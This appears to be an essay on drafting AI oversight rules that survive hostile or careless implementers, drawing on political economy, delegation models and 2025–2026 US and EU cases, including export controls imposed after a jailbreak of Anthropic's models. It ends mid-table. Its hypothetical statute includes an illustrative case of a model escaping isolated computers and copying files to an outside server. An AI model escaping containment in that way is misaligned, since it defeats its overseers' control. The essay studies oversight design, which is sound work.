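# Designing AI oversight rules that stay safe under a hostile or careless future implementer

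## Who writes an oversight rule and who carries it out

An AI oversight rule is a provision, in law or in a company's own policy, that lets someone examine, restrict or stop an AI system. Many recent rules concern frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models, which laws often define by the amount of computation used to train them. The drafter is whoever writes the rule, such as a legislature, a ministry, treaty negotiators or a company. The implementer is whoever later applies it, such as an agency, a minister, a president, or the same company under different managers. The implementer can be applying the rule years after it was written, and the drafter rarely chooses who will hold that power.

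Drafters cannot avoid this problem by settling everything in advance. *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments*, from the legal research institute LawAI, argues that Congress cannot foresee, let alone decide, every design choice that matters in the US government's own AI systems, and that relying on the executive branch's good faith is equally unwise. Every rule leaves something to the implementer, so the drafter has to ask how much harm a hostile or careless one could do.

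### One rule from enactment to shutdown

Most oversight rules have the same six parts. The table illustrates them using the terms of a fictional statute, the Model Safety Act, which a fictional AI Safety Office applies.

| Part | Question | Terms of the invented Act |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Whom does the rule cover? | Developers of models above a set amount of training computation, which the Office may revise |
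| Trigger | What sets it off? | Evidence that a model poses a grave risk to public safety |
| Power | What may the implementer order? | Suspension of training or public access for up to 30 days, renewable |
| Procedure | What must happen first? | A written finding (a recorded statement of facts and reasons) and 48 hours for the developer to answer |
| Review | Who may contest the decision? | The developer, in a federal court |
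| Sanction | What follows disobedience? | A fine for each day |

Suppose the legislature passes the Act. It has no effect until the legislature also funds the Office and somebody appoints a director. In the second year, the Office issues a regulation that sets the computation figure and tells developers how to report accidents. In the fifth year, a developer reports that a model under test got out of its isolated computers and copied files to an outside server. Two engineers at the Office read the report, ask for the logs and write a memo. The director signs a written finding. The developer replies within the 48 hours allowed that it has fixed the fault, but the director disagrees and orders a suspension. That night the company cuts off service to its customers, including a few hospitals. Its lawyers ask a judge to lift the order. The order expires on day 30 unless the director renews it.

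Each step depended on a person who could have acted differently without any change to the text of the Act. This is easy to miss when it comes to scope, meaning which models the law covers. *LawAI's comments on the Draft Report*, a response by Bullock, Arnold and Bernardo to a California working group on frontier models, says that having a capable body regularly update which models a policy covers is a critical design consideration. It suggests periodic reviews, a clause stating the law's purpose, and naming who is to make the updates. If nobody at the Office revisits the figure from year two, the law in year five will not cover a dangerous model that better methods can train with less computation.

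### Three implementers and two errors

A faithful implementer shares the drafters' aim, a careless one lacks the attention or competence to pursue it, and a hostile one pursues an opposing aim. "Hostile" describes the implementer's relation to the drafters and is not a moral judgment. For example, a government that won an election on a promise to deregulate AI is a hostile implementer of an AI safety law, even if its ministers are honest.

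An oversight power can fail through neglect, when nobody uses it though the need arises, or through misuse, when somebody uses it for a purpose it was not meant for. Careless and hostile implementers can each cause both failures. A careless director of the AI Safety Office might leave a company's report that its model has escaped unread, or might misread a test and suspend a harmless model that hospitals depend on. A hostile director might ignore an escape report from a friendly company and suspend the model of a company that criticised the president.

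Drafters who guard against misuse of a power often make neglect of it more likely, and vice versa. Suppose they require a judge's approval and a high standard of proof before any suspension. This makes it harder for a director to pursue a political vendetta, but it also gives a careless director more reasons to ignore a report, and gives a hostile director who wants to do nothing a respectable excuse. Suppose instead they write that the Office *must* suspend any model after a reported escape. A careless director then has to act, but a hostile one needs only a report to justify a suspension, and a rival company may be glad to supply it.

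### What a successor must do to undo a rule

The damage also depends on the rule's legal form. Four forms matter most in the United States, and some are much easier for a successor to undo than others.

A statute is an act of Congress, and only another statute can repeal it. Repeal takes majorities in both houses and a president's signature, or enough votes to override a veto, so a new president can't change the text alone. But statutes are also hard to pass. Liu (2026), in *How AI's Soft Law Sandcastles Can Become Hard Law Skyscrapers*, gives the example of the AI Civil Rights Act, which Senator Ed Markey introduced in 2024 and again in December 2025 and which had not reached a floor vote by September 2026.

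An agency needs authority from a statute to issue a regulation. Under the Administrative Procedure Act, the agency ordinarily has to publish a proposal, take comments and explain its choice, and a court can strike down the regulation if the agency skipped these steps. A successor who wants to repeal the regulation ordinarily has to repeat them, which takes months at least and invites a lawsuit.

An executive order is far easier to issue and revoke. Neither the Constitution nor any statute sets a general procedure for issuing one, according to *Executive Orders* (Richards 2021), a Congressional Research Service report. President Kennedy set a procedure by executive order in 1962, but presidents have ignored it without legal consequence. The Supreme Court has held that the president's own actions are not directly reviewable under the Administrative Procedure Act, although people can challenge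 what an agency does to carry out an order. A later president can generally revoke any order. *Executive Orders and Presidential Transitions* (Congressional Research Service 2024) traces one policy through four presidents. In April 1992, George H. W. Bush ordered federal contractors to tell their workers that they need not join a union. Bill Clinton ended the requirement in February 1993, George W. Bush restored it in February 2001, and Barack Obama ended it again in January 2009. The government can also use less formal instruments, such as letters. The law firm Spencer Fane reports that in 2026 the Commerce Department lifted controls on the AI company Anthropic by letter, while reserving a right to reimpose them without defining the criteria for doing so.

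A voluntary commitment is not legally binding. Executive Order 14409, of June 2026, combines the two weakest forms of rule, an executive order and a voluntary commitment. It sets up a voluntary scheme in which companies submit unreleased frontier models for federal assessment up to 30 days before releasing them to trusted partners, and it forbids any mandatory licence. A company can stop taking part, or a president can cancel the scheme.

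However, a rule's legal rank does not determine how long it lasts. Liu describes how a voluntary cybersecurity framework from 2014 became entrenched. Auditors of federal agencies built their annual scoring around it, a 2017 order then required agencies to use it, and several states wrote it into statutes that protect companies from lawsuits over data breaches. By then, a president who disliked the framework would have had to remove it from many places at once. The Obama administration's voluntary privacy principles of 2012 had no such support, and no legislator sponsored the bill that would have made them enforceable.

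### From Hume's knaves to robust political economy

People worried about unknown successors long before AI. Hume's 1741 essay *Of the Independency of Parliament* takes up an existing maxim that whoever designs a constitution should suppose every man a knave, with no end but private interest. Hume thought it odd that a maxim should be "true in politics, which is false in fact". His explanation was that people are more honest in private than in public life, because a man who acts with a party is sure of its approval and soon learns to despise what opponents think of him. A later remark in the essay fits the drafter's problem even more closely. The crown's power always rests with one person, and people differ in ambition and capacity, so no fixed amount suits every king, and a power "too great in one hand, may become too little in another".

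*The Federalist 51*, an essay of February 1788 that historians usually credit to James Madison, argues that a government's design must first enable it to control the governed and then oblige it to control itself. To do this, the essay proposes giving each branch both the power and the personal motive to resist the others. It also warns of both neglect and misuse. A president with an absolute veto might not use it with "the requisite firmness" on ordinary occasions, and on extraordinary occasions "it might be perfidiously abused".

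Two centuries later, a group of economists formalized the idea and named it "robust political economy". Levy (2002), in *Robust Institutions*, starts with an assumption τ that a design depends on, such as that officials are public-spirited. U(I | τ) is the performance of institution I when τ holds, and U(I | ∼τ) is its performance when τ fails. The institution is robust if the loss, U(I | τ) − U(I | ∼τ), stays below some finite bound m. (The inequality in the article runs the other way, but the text is clear that the loss must have a ceiling.) Levy borrowed the idea from statistics. The standard method of fitting a line to data is the best one when the errors follow a bell curve, but it can perform arbitrarily badly when they do not. A cautious statistician therefore accepts slightly less accuracy in the ideal case to protect against large failures in other cases.

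Suppose, for illustration, that a broad shutdown power is worth 100 under a faithful successor and −300 under a hostile one, while a narrow power is worth 80 and −20. If the chance of a hostile successor is p, the broad power is worth 100 − 400p on average and the narrow one 80 − 100p. The narrow power is better when p is above one in fifteen, or about 7 per cent. A drafter who cannot estimate p can still compare the worst cases, where the narrow power is far better, at −20 against −300.

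Boettke and Leeson (2004), in *Liberalism, Socialism, and Robust Political Economy*, argue for testing institutions without assuming either that people mean well or that they know enough. The test therefore covers the careless implementer as well as the hostile one. They used it to defend free markets against central planning, but a reader can reject that conclusion and keep the test. Cowen (2024), in *Robust Against Whom?*, argues that the approach may not hold up against particularly bad conduct. Hume's method controls a knave through the knave's own interest, so it is less effective against an official who will accept personal harm to wreck the rule.

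Farrant (2004), in *Robust Institutions*, a reply to Levy under the same main title, points out that a statistical method is robust as a matter of mathematics, while a constitutional limit is only as robust as the people who enforce it. On this reading, Levy stops assuming that government officials are benevolent but still assumes that the enforcer is. In the invented Act, every restraint on a hostile director depends on a judge who is willing to lift the order.

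Vermeule, in *Optimizing Constitutionalism*, a chapter of the 2014 book *The Constitution of Risk*, objects to worst-case design in general. He argues that precautions against abuse can be futile, create other risks, or cause the abuse they are meant to prevent. Alexander Hamilton argued this way against a ban on peacetime armies, saying it would protect liberty from the government but expose it to invaders, who would destroy it just as surely. Vermeule advises weighing the risks of action and inaction together, and accepting that the best level of abuse is above zero. This is a fair correction to anyone who would prevent misuse regardless of the consequences. But it requires the drafter to estimate risks that depend on people nobody has yet appointed, and the worst-case comparison is useful in that situation.

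### Do rules for knaves make knaves?

Another objection is that suspicion is self-fulfilling. Frey, in *A constitution for knaves crowds out civic virtues*, argues that distrustful laws risk destroying the goodwill of citizens and politicians. People who feel controlled stop motivating themselves, and people whose good motives go unacknowledged lose some of them. For example, an engineer who took a pay cut to work on safety at the AI Safety Office, and who needs five signatures to open an inquiry, may go back to industry and be replaced by someone who doesn't mind the restriction.

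The evidence that crowding out happens is good. *Economic Incentives and Social Preferences*, by Bowles and Polanía-Reyes, surveyed fifty experiments and found that crowding out was common and that the opposite effect, in which incentives strengthen good motives, was less so. Evidence about constitutions is thinner. *Trusting Constitutions* (Frey, Stutzer and Benz, 2001) examines how much income taxpayers hid in the 26 Swiss cantons in 1965, 1970 and 1978. The hidden share was 7.7 percentage points below the average in cantons with strong direct democracy and 4 points above it in purely representative cantons. The likelihood of an audit and the size of the fine had no statistically significant effect. But cantons differ in many ways that such a regression cannot capture, and the study covers taxpayers, not officials with power over others. The trusting arrangement in this study is also the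 referendum, which places trust in voters and lets them check the people in office by overruling them.

Defenders of the maxim also reply that guarding against dishonesty need not insult anyone. In a comparison Levy quotes from the economists Geoffrey Brennan and James Buchanan, someone hires a builder they believe is honest but still has a lawyer write the contract as if the builder meant to cheat. And if Hume was right about parties, politics produces knaves whether or not the constitution guards against them, so removing the limits would not bring virtue back. Limits can even protect a decent official, who can answer a minister's improper request by pointing to the written finding that the law requires. The objection still matters when choosing which limits to impose. Frey and colleagues found that outside controls weaken motivation when people perceive them as controlling and strengthen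 it when people perceive them as supportive. A good engineer would probably accept a duty to give reasons more readily than a duty to ask permission.

### Graceful degradation

Asterisk's *AI policy must fail gracefully*, an essay of May 2026, applies this line of thought to AI policy using an idea from engineering. A system degrades gracefully if it keeps working, less well, when a part of it fails, as an aeroplane can land after an engine dies. The essay argues that American AI policy has relied on one part, the executive branch, and cites President Biden's 2023 order on AI, which the next administration revoked in its first week. It says policy should instead be "somewhat user-agnostic", written in the knowledge that one's allies will not always be in power. It proposes spreading authority and expertise through a whistleblower bill with a route to the courts, technical advisers who answer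 to Congress, and a federally funded network to help state attorneys general judge AI products. The essay concedes that divided authority will also slow a future government with good intentions.

The analogy with engine failure fits neglect better than misuse. A failed engine stops working, whereas a hostile implementer still has control and uses it for a different purpose. The remedies also address neglect better, because they provide a second route when the first official does nothing but offer less protection from an official who uses an existing power against the wrong target.

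The essay also predicts that capacity established by statute will outlast capacity that an administration sets up by itself. That is probably true as a rule of thumb, but a statute doesn't guarantee funding. The essay's model for the congressional advisers is the Office of Technology Assessment, which Congress created in 1972 to give itself independent technical advice and stopped funding in 1995.

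## How implementers have neglected, dismantled or redirected oversight

Congress closed the Office of Technology Assessment by defunding it, and never repealed the statute that created it. Two American law review articles describe how presidents can do something similar without a vote in Congress.

Jody Freeman and Sharon Jacobs, in *Structural Deregulation* (2021), distinguish the repeal of particular rules from attacks on an agency's capacity to do its job. A repeal is public, and opponents can sue over it. An attack on capacity consists of management decisions that look minor one at a time, such as leaving posts empty, moving money to other work, sidelining specialists or overloading staff with busywork. Moving an office can be especially effective. When the first Trump administration moved the headquarters of the Bureau of Land Management, which manages federal land, from Washington to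 Colorado, the Bureau's legal duties stayed the same, but 287 of the 328 affected employees left instead of relocating.

David Noll's *Administrative Sabotage* (2022) is about agencies that set out to destroy a programme that a statute tells them to run. Noll distinguishes this from shirking, where officials do too little, and from drift, where they slowly move away from what Congress wanted. He argues that presidents ask for sabotage because repeal is difficult and politically damaging. If he is right, putting a rule in a statute makes sabotage more attractive to a president who wants the rule gone, because the rule is harder to repeal. Noll looks for protection more in the design of each programme, such as who leads the agency and how broad its powers are, than in the general law that governs all agencies.

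### Neglect: missed deadlines and an unpublished blacklist

The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, fell behind schedule even though no one hostile to it was in charge of implementing it. The Act's heaviest duties concern "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants or scores people for credit. Companies that make these systems were originally due to start managing risks, keeping records and allowing for human oversight from 2 August 2026. The Act states these duties in general terms and leaves the detail to technical standards, and a company that follows the standards is legally presumed to comply. In May 2023 the European Commission asked CEN and CENELEC, two European standards bodies, to write the standards by the end of April 2025, but they missed the deadline. Many member states also missed the 2 August 2025 deadline for naming their enforcement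 authorities.

In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the duties, citing both delays. Under its plan, the duties would have begun some months after the Commission itself decided that the standards and other aids were ready, or on a final date if that came first. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, took that decision away from the Commission and in May 2026 agreed on fixed dates. Stand-alone high-risk systems have until 2 December 2027, 16 months later than planned. AI built into regulated products, such as lifts, has until 2 August 2028, a year later than planned.

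There is a reasonable case for the delay, since companies can't easily comply with duties that nobody has spelled out or get answers from authorities that don't exist. But the Act also gave the Commission the power to write common specifications itself when standards are late, and the Commission asked for more time instead. The bodies and governments that missed the deadlines faced no penalty, while job applicants and borrowers will wait longer for protection.

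An official at the US Commerce Department may have neglected oversight deliberately. The Department's Bureau of Industry and Security administers export controls, the rules on what American companies may send or disclose to foreigners, and keeps a trade blacklist called the Entity List. *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026) cites a Reuters report that the Department had published no additions to the list since October 2025, although a committee of several agencies had approved more than 100 companies for it, including the Chinese AI developer DeepSeek. Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who heads the bureau, had reportedly held the additions back to avoid raising tensions with China. Meanwhile, the bureau was asking Congress to raise its enforcement budget from $122 million to $301 million (S&P Global, 2026). More money would not obviously fix the delay, since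 the committee had already approved the companies and the Department only had to publish their names.

### Dismantling: an order, a new name and a memo

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, on safe and trustworthy AI, on 30 October 2023. Among other things, it required developers of the largest models to report to the government on training and safety tests. President Trump rescinded it on 20 January 2025, the day he returned to office, in an order that cancelled dozens of Biden's actions (Congressional Research Service, *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). Three days later, he ordered officials to find what agencies had done under Biden's order and to suspend, revise or rescind anything that conflicted with the new policy.

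In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed making the reports a routine duty, but it had not issued a final rule by January. The new administration could therefore abandon the proposal without going through the slow procedure for repealing a final rule.

The Commerce Department set up the AI Safety Institute in late 2023 inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology. In August 2024 the Institute signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI that gave it access to their major models before and after release. On 3 June 2025 Howard Lutnick, the new Commerce Secretary, renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). CAISI kept the job of testing for cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and took on the jobs of assessing foreign competitors' systems and helping to resist foreign regulation of American companies. The Congressional Research Service describes a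 wider shift in federal policy from safety, such as aligning models with human values, to security against outside threats.

No statute fixed the Institute's mission, so an announcement was enough to redefine it. "Dismantling" is partly too strong a word, though, because the testing capacity survived when the Institute was renamed CAISI. The government needed that capacity a year later, when CAISI's researchers examined the safeguards on Anthropic's newest model. An administration with no interest in AI safety still found CAISI's skills useful, which may be a lesson for drafters who want a body to survive a hostile successor.

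The Cyber Safety Review Board lost all its members in January 2025. Biden had ordered the creation of this panel of officials and private experts in 2021, and it investigated major hacks roughly as accident investigators study plane crashes. In 2024 it published a report that blamed Microsoft for avoidable failures after Chinese hackers had read American officials' email. By January 2025 it was investigating Salt Typhoon, a Chinese espionage campaign inside American telephone networks, but had published nothing on it. On 20 January the acting Secretary of Homeland Security, Benjamine Huffman, sent a memo that ended the membership of all the department's advisory committees, including the board. His stated aim was to stop the misuse of resources and put national security first. Biden's order stayed in force, so the board still existed on paper.

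An investigation is easy to stop in this way because most of its value comes from the final report. A successor who ends it in the second month never has to respond to its findings.

### Redirection: the export controls of June 2026

Section 3(c) of Trump's Executive Order 14409 of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register 2026), says that the section does not authorise any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. The clause means only that the section creates no licensing power. It does not ban licensing, though it looked like a promise to developers. Section 5 leaves agencies' existing statutory powers intact and rules out any right that a company could enforce in court. Ten days after the order, the Commerce Department used a 2018 export statute to require a licence for two AI models.

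Both models came from Anthropic. In April 2026 the company had announced Mythos, which it gave only to selected organisations because the model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. On 9 June it released Fable 5, a version with added safeguards, to the general public. Anthropic's relations with the government's security agencies were already poor. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) relates a Washington Post account of the reasons. The administration had approved a list of 111 organisations for access to Mythos, and Anthropic then told officials that it had added about 50 more, including a South Korean telecoms company that officials suspected of ties to China. The National Security Agency was pressing for emergency export controls before Fable came out.

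Then researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, found a jailbreak in Fable, a way around the model's safeguards. On 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it to White House officials during a call about something else. They encouraged him to tell the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, and he did that day. On 12 June officials demanded that Anthropic fix the jailbreak or withdraw the models, and the Commerce Department set a 90-minute deadline. A letter from Lutnick arrived just after 5 p.m. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 were offline by 10 p.m.

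Lutnick's letter required a licence before any foreign national, in any country, could use the models. Because US export rules count disclosure to a foreigner inside the United States as an export, the requirement also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no effective way to check its users' nationality, so it cut off everyone, including Americans, although the letter had not ordered a shutdown.

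Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a law firm's analysis, sets out the letter's two legal grounds. The first was a power in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 to place interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The second was a regulation on goods and technology that might reach military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. Both were a weak basis for the licence requirement. Customers use these models remotely, and in 2009, 2011 and 2014 the bureau had issued opinions that remote access to cloud software is not an export. A bill to give the bureau power over remote access was still pending in Congress, which suggests that at least some legislators thought the bureau lacked that power. The second ground also concerns particular countries, whereas the licence requirement applied worldwide.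 Mayer Brown does accept that the models' reported hacking abilities gave the Department some factual basis for its fears.

The choice of instrument mattered as much as the choice of statute. The Department used an "is-informed" letter, which tells one company that it needs a licence for a given transaction. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) notes that the Department has used such letters fairly regularly for chip exports to China, and that the government does not publish them. At a House hearing in July, Kessler testified that no interagency review had taken place and that the law required none, S&P Global reported. An ordinary licence application also goes to the State, Defense and Energy departments. The 2018 Act requires an interagency process and public notice before the Department identifies an emerging technology for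 control. Four House members from both parties had already asked Lutnick whether the Department had complied with these requirements, or on what basis it could skip them, in a letter of 18 June, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Office of Representative Liccardo 2026). When a law offers a slow public route and a fast private one to roughly the same result, an implementer who is in a hurry or has something to hide will take the fast one.

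### A security measure or retaliation?

The government feared that military-intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could exploit the models, according to a copy of Lutnick's letter that Reuters saw and Dawn reported. Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026) describes a fuller account that David Sacks, a presidential adviser, posted on X. Sacks said that a trusted partner had come forward with a jailbreak that opened up Mythos's hacking abilities. He said the administration asked Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, to fix it or take the model down, and acted "reluctantly" after Amodei refused. He denied any link to earlier disputes. Kessler later told the House that the decision rested on the government's evaluation of the risks and not on a phone call.

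Anthropic disputed most of this. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the company complained that the letter gave no specific details of the security concern. It had watched a demonstration of the jailbreak, which exposed a few minor, previously known flaws, and found that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find them without a jailbreak. It argued that no company could release a new model under this standard. Anthropic also told Axios, for *They screwed us* (2026), that the government had explicitly approved Fable's release. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter in its support.

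The charge of retaliation rests mostly on a dispute from earlier in 2026, when the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to allow certain military uses of its models. Just Security found it unclear why the Department had singled out Anthropic's models, and noted speculation that the government was targeting the company. *AI Regulation Should Be Rational, Not Retaliatory* (Noble and McSherry, 2026) called the administration's approach to AI safety haphazard at best and unconstitutional at worst. Some officials were certainly angry, and the headline of the Axios story quotes one of them.

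The best evidence against a simple vendetta against Anthropic is that two weeks later the government also restricted OpenAI, a company on much better terms with it. *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (Axios, 2026) cites a source who said officials stepped in because the new model had "Mythos-like" capability. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), a fierce critique from the left-leaning Center for American Progress, concedes that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same. Still, the government treated Anthropic more harshly, giving it a 90-minute deadline and threatening criminal penalties, whereas OpenAI received a request before its launch. OpenAI's existing GPT-5.5 also stayed on sale throughout.

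Carelessness would also explain a good deal. According to Lau and colleagues, White House officials at first insisted that Anthropic guarantee that nobody could bypass the safeguards on any of its frontier models, which security experts thought might be impossible. The demand could have been a pretext, but it could equally have come from worried officials who lacked technical advice.

The public evidence doesn't settle the motive. A faithful official alarmed by Amazon's report, a careless one and a hostile one looking for an excuse could all have sent the same letter, because nothing obliged any of them to publish the evidence or explain why similar models stayed online. Even if the motive was good, the power may have been the wrong one. Congress had given nobody express authority to stop the release of a dangerous AI model, so officials who thought they needed to stop one used an export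 law. Gaps in oversight law encourage officials to redirect other powers in this way. Anthropic itself said that the government should have a power to block unsafe releases, through a fair and transparent process set out in statute.

### How the controls ended

The Department relaxed the controls in stages. On 26 June Lutnick lifted them on Mythos 5 for roughly 100 vetted American companies, federal agencies and national laboratories, along with their foreign staff. He withdrew the rest on 30 June, after 18 days of controls, and Fable's users had access again by 1 July.

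In return, Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99 per cent of cases, though it acknowledged that the filter also flags harmless coding requests more often. CAISI's researchers tested the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, found both extremely strong. That finding is a little awkward for the Department, because CAISI is part of it and the old safeguards were the ones in place on 12 June. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) lists wider commitments in Lutnick's letter: to detect and deal with security risks, to work with the government on standards for future releases, and to report malicious activity. Anthropic also promised the government access to frontier models before release and computing power for joint research.

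No statute required any of this. Some of it may well be good policy, and much of it resembles what a faithful drafter would put in a law. But the government obtained it privately from one company while that company's best product was off the market. The full terms remain undisclosed, and Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the controls if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. His letter did not provide for notice, a hearing or an appeal before he reimposed them.

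### GPT-5.6 and the unpublished framework

The administration obtained the next restriction without a legal document. Two White House offices, for cybersecurity and for science policy, asked OpenAI to hold back its next model, GPT-5.6, while the administration built its testing scheme. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reports that OpenAI released the model on 26 June to around 20 companies whose participation the government had approved. OpenAI wrote that such a process should not become the long-term default because it keeps the best tools from people who need them, including cyber defenders. It agreed because it thought this was the quickest way to a general release, which the administration approved on 8 July.

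Critics called the result a licensing system in all but name. Kessler gave them some support in July, when a congressman asked whether the government could compel the next company to come forward. He replied that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the path in the June order. But the threat may not explain OpenAI's decision. Axios's source said the company had been working with the administration on the release since before Anthropic's models went offline, and a company might also agree in order to keep good relations with the government.

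The June order had also given agencies 60 days to design the voluntary framework, and they reportedly finished in early August. At a meeting on 4 August, officials told a handful of companies that the framework would not be published, according to Semafor's *White House's AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026). Some in the industry worried that firms not at the meeting would not volunteer for a process they knew so little about. Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026) reported in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* that one of the framework's terms exempts cheaper models that anyone can download.

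There is a decent argument for keeping the tests secret. The order calls for a classified method of measuring hacking ability, and publishing it might help developers train models to pass or show foreign services what American agencies worry about. The argument is much weaker for the rest of the framework, such as which models it covers, how long a review takes and who chooses the trusted partners. In August a group of senators asked for the standards behind any restriction and offered to take sensitive parts of the answer in a classified annex (Office of Senator Schiff, 2026). On 9 September a coalition urged Trump to release the framework, in a letter published by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026).

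Secrecy makes misuse hard to detect. The Center for American Progress imagines an administration that makes the Republican National Committee, but not its Democratic counterpart, a trusted partner with early access to new models before an election. There is no evidence that anything like this has happened, but if the rule is unpublished, a rejected applicant can't tell whether officials applied it or did someone a favour.

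On 13 October the framework was still secret. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed basic unknowns, including which models the framework covers, who has seen it and whether it stops companies from sharing models with foreign governments. By then the administration had added another voluntary instrument, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump and AI companies signed on 29 September (Arnold & Porter, *What's In A Name?*, 2026). Reuters reported on 3 December that six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month, with minimum standards for internal controls due by 31 January 2027. Outsiders can at least check whether these deadlines are met.

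### Failures that leave no record

These cases are a poor basis for estimating how often implementers fail. All of them became public because somebody produced a document or complained, while faithful implementation, such as an official reading an incident report and dealing with it properly, attracts little attention. The revocation of Biden's order, the renaming of the Safety Institute and the end of the review board also followed a single change of president, so they are closer to one observation than to three.

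Cases of quiet compliance are even harder to count. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, and others reported that officials asked Amodei to withdraw Fable voluntarily before the June letter, and that he refused. If he had agreed, the public might have learned only that Anthropic had taken a product down to fix a fault. There would have been no licence requirement for lawyers to analyse and perhaps no hearing. A company that delays a model or changes what the model will answer after a friendly call from an official has strong reason to keep the call secret, especially if it expects to need the official's goodwill again.

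How often an implementer formally uses a power can be a misleading measure of its effect. A power that officials have used only once may be dormant, or people may fear it so much that officials haven't needed to use it again. Formal uses can also stay hidden when officials make them by private letter. When four House members wrote to Lutnick in June, they had to ask whether any other AI developer had received such a letter.

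## How much discretion to give an unknown successor

The export law of 2018 left the Commerce Department to decide which emerging technologies were essential to national security, and eight years later the Department decided that two AI models were. A drafter who wanted to prevent a repeat could write the next law to leave officials nothing to decide, but then an official who saw an unforeseen danger would be unable to act on it. Discretion is the range of choices a rule leaves to the implementer. Since the 1970s, economists and political scientists have studied how much discretion to give an implementer who knows more than the drafter but may want something different.

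### The delegation model

The economist Bengt Holmström set out the basic model in the 1970s, and Nahum Melumad and Toshiyuki Shibano worked out a well-known version in 1991. The drafter chooses a set of permitted actions. The implementer then learns something the drafter could not know, such as how dangerous a new AI model is, and takes whichever permitted action it likes best. The drafter can't pay for good choices or fine bad ones, so it can control the implementer only through the permitted set. Enlarging the set lets the implementer make more use of what it has learned, but also gives it more room to pursue its own aims.

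Epstein and O'Halloran (1999), in *The Nondelegation Doctrine and the Separation of Powers*, compare Congress's decision about whether to delegate with a firm's decision about whether to make a part or buy it from a supplier. Congress can write the details of a policy itself, which takes time and expertise it may not have, or leave them to an agency and lose some control. Airline safety is their easy case for delegation, because the subject is technical and everyone in government wants fewer crashes. By contrast, Congress writes tax law in great detail, because tax breaks for particular industries are politically valuable and legislators want to keep control of them. AI oversight is a harder case because it is at least as technical as airline safety, but the two parties, and successive presidents, disagree about its purpose.

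A law can also fall between these extremes. One of Epstein and O'Halloran's examples is a statute that lets an agency set farm price supports anywhere between 60 and 90 per cent of a benchmark. The agency can still respond to a bad harvest, but it can't abolish the supports or double them.

### Why the range narrows as aims diverge

Suppose the regulator implementing an AI oversight rule chooses a level of strictness between 0, which leaves a model alone, and 1, which shuts it down indefinitely. The right level, t, depends on how dangerous the model is, and the rule's drafter thinks every value from 0 to 1 is equally likely. The drafter's loss is the square of the gap between the chosen level and t, so an error twice as large is four times as bad. The implementer will know t but will always want to be stricter than the drafter would, by an amount b.

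The drafter sets a ceiling, y. The implementer picks t + b, overshooting by b, unless that exceeds the ceiling, in which case it picks y. The best ceiling equals the average right level in the cases where the ceiling binds, because otherwise the drafter would gain by moving the ceiling toward that average. Those cases run from t = y − b to t = 1, so their average is (y − b + 1)/2. Setting this equal to y gives y = 1 − b.

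An implementer with a bias of 0.1 therefore gets a ceiling of 0.9, and one with a bias of 0.3 gets 0.7. At a bias of 0.5 the ceiling is 0.5, which is also the lowest level the implementer would ever want. It always picks 0.5, so the result is the same as under a fixed rule.

Political scientists use the term "ally principle" for the idea that, all else equal, people delegate more to those who share their preferences. Gersen and Vermeule (2012) argue in *Delegating to Enemies* that the principle is sometimes backwards, and that it can be rational to give power to opponents or to people whose preferences are still uncertain. For instance, a legislature that the public considers too friendly to AI companies might let a known sceptic decide on exemptions, because the public would trust an exemption that a sceptic granted. The ally principle still holds in the simple model, but if a law lasts,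 a drafter who grants wide discretion because they trust the current director also grants it to every later director.

*Optimal Delegation under Unknown Bias* (Tanner, 2018) explains why the permitted set in this model is a single range with no gaps. If the law forbids levels between 0.4 and 0.6, an implementer who wants 0.5 has to choose 0.4 or 0.6. Across all cases, the gap leaves the average error unchanged but makes the errors more spread out, which is worse for a drafter who especially dislikes large errors.

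### A worked example with a hostile successor

The derivation above assumes that the drafter knows the implementer's bias, which is rarely true of a successor. The following example is only an illustration, with numbers chosen to keep the arithmetic short. With probability q the successor is hostile and always picks the strictest permitted level, whatever the facts. Otherwise it is faithful and picks the right level, or the ceiling c if the right level is higher. The drafter's expected loss is

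(1 − q)(1 − c)³/3 + q(1/3 − c + c²).

The left-hand term is the loss from limiting a faithful implementer to c when a model is dangerous enough to need more. The right-hand term is the loss from a hostile implementer who always picks c. Raising the ceiling c reduces the first and, once c is above a half, increases the second. The total is lowest where (1 − q)(1 − c)² = q(2c − 1), which simplifies to c = 1/(1 + √q).

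At q = 1/4, the best ceiling is 2/3, with an expected loss of 1/27, or about 0.037. Full discretion raises the expected loss to 1/12, or about 0.083, because a faithful successor makes no errors but a hostile one shuts down every model. A fixed rule that sets strictness at 1/2 for everyone also has an expected loss of 1/12, because it ignores the facts. The results for other values of q are as follows.

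| Chance of a hostile successor | Best ceiling | Loss with best ceiling | Loss with full discretion | Loss with fixed rule at 1/2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
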